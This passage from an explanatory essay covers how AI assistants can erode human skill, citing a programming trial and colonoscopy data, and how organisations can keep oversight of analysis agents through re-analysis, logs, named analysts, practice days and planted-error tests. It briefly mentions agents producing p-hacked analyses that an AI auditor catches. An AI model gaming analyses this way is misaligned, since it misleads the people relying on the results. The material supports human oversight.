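The best experiment concerns people who are still learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, describes a trial at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant, and they averaged 50% in a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill an overseer needs most. The assistant did not make people significantly faster.

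Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it for explanations tended to score well, while those who handed over the whole task scored badly, though the groups may have differed in other ways. The trial tested a chat assistant on a short task followed by an immediate quiz, so it can't show what happens after a year of working with an agent. It also measured people's failure to gain new skill, not the loss of skill they already had.

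The evidence on whether using AI weakens people's own skills comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, expects a similar decline among pathologists who let AI do the routine examination of bone marrow samples, but supports this with an argument and no measurements.

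Nobody seems to have followed data analysts for months to see whether they get worse at finding errors. Analysts do seem to have checking skills that could decline, since experts examined more of the agent's output in the small data science test described earlier. Experienced radiologists also resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones in the mammogram experiment.

Expertise may help less with judgement calls, since it did not reliably protect people in the trial where coin flips decided the agent's opinions. So if analysts do lose skill, the most likely result is that they will miss more errors.

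### What organisations can do about it

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to software and working practices. Developers could ask people to record their own view before seeing the agent's, require a check before any step with serious consequences, and group related actions for review together. Employers could limit long sessions, rotate people between tasks, drop output targets that put careful reviewers at a disadvantage, and bar anyone who benefits from approving a result from reviewing it. The researchers want organisations to combine such measures but have not tested a combination. Four organisational checks are especially relevant to data analysis.

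Suppose a company produces 2,000 analyses a year, of which 100 (5%) are wrong, and has someone independent redo a random sample of 60 from the raw data. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong analysis is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. On average it would contain three, so the other 97 would go out uncorrected. Random re-analysis can estimate the error rate, but only roughly, because three errors in 60 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%. If each re-analysis takes two days, the sample takes 120 working days.

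Agents could do re-analysis much more cheaply, since Gao and Xiao's system reassessed published studies for less than $100 each. But an agent that runs on the same model as the first analysis may make the same choices, and a person who has seen the first answer may anchor on it. Two sound analyses can also disagree, so a mismatch doesn't prove that either is wrong. Re-analysis does find discrepancies, but no trial has shown that organisations that use it make fewer mistakes.

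One check is to disclose prompts and discarded analyses. Keeping these records takes little effort because agents can log their work automatically. Reading them takes far longer, and they may contain confidential data. The evidence for this check is fairly good and comes from data analysis itself. When given full transcripts, Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor rejected far more of the p-hacking runs than of the neutral ones.

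A log that the system writes automatically is safer than disclosure that depends on people's honesty. Deloitte had a disclosure policy and did not follow it, and senior officers in Birmingham did not know that a colleague had used Copilot. Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but will not require them to publish the logs.

Naming a responsible analyst takes the least effort of any measure on paper, but that person needs time to understand the analysis. Without that time, the name only identifies whom to blame. Both Deloitte and the police had people in charge of the work, and the errors still got through. A name helps investigators afterwards, as the police watchdog's list shows. Gitau notes that the AI Act does not settle how to divide responsibility between the clinician who accepts an AI's advice, the developer and the hospital.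 The same question arises when an analyst signs an agent's work.

A signature is also poor evidence of who made the choices, since most participants in the coin-flip trial explained their decisions without mentioning the agent. An organisation could ask the named analyst to show how the result changes under the main alternatives, which would at least reveal whether anyone had tried them.

**Regular practice without AI** could cancel much of the time the agent saves, since one day a fortnight is 10% of an analyst's working time. The evidence that it preserves skill is indirect. The programming trial suggests that people learn more when they do the work themselves, and the study of Polish clinics suggests that experts may lose skill when they don't, but neither tested whether practice days prevent that loss. The case is strongest for junior analysts, who have not yet learned to recognise a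 bad result.

An organisation could have analysts do the random re-analyses without AI. The same work would give them practice on real problems and make their results more independent of the agent's.

None of these four measures directly shows how many errors a reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring this by planting known errors in an agent's output. If a reviewer catches 14 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 35%, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The organisation has to remove every planted error before the work goes out, and the researchers warn that managers could misuse the scores to judge staff. The catch rate also covers only the kinds of error planted, so a company that planted deleted rows and wrong totals would still not know how often its reviewers notice that an agent has misunderstood the question.
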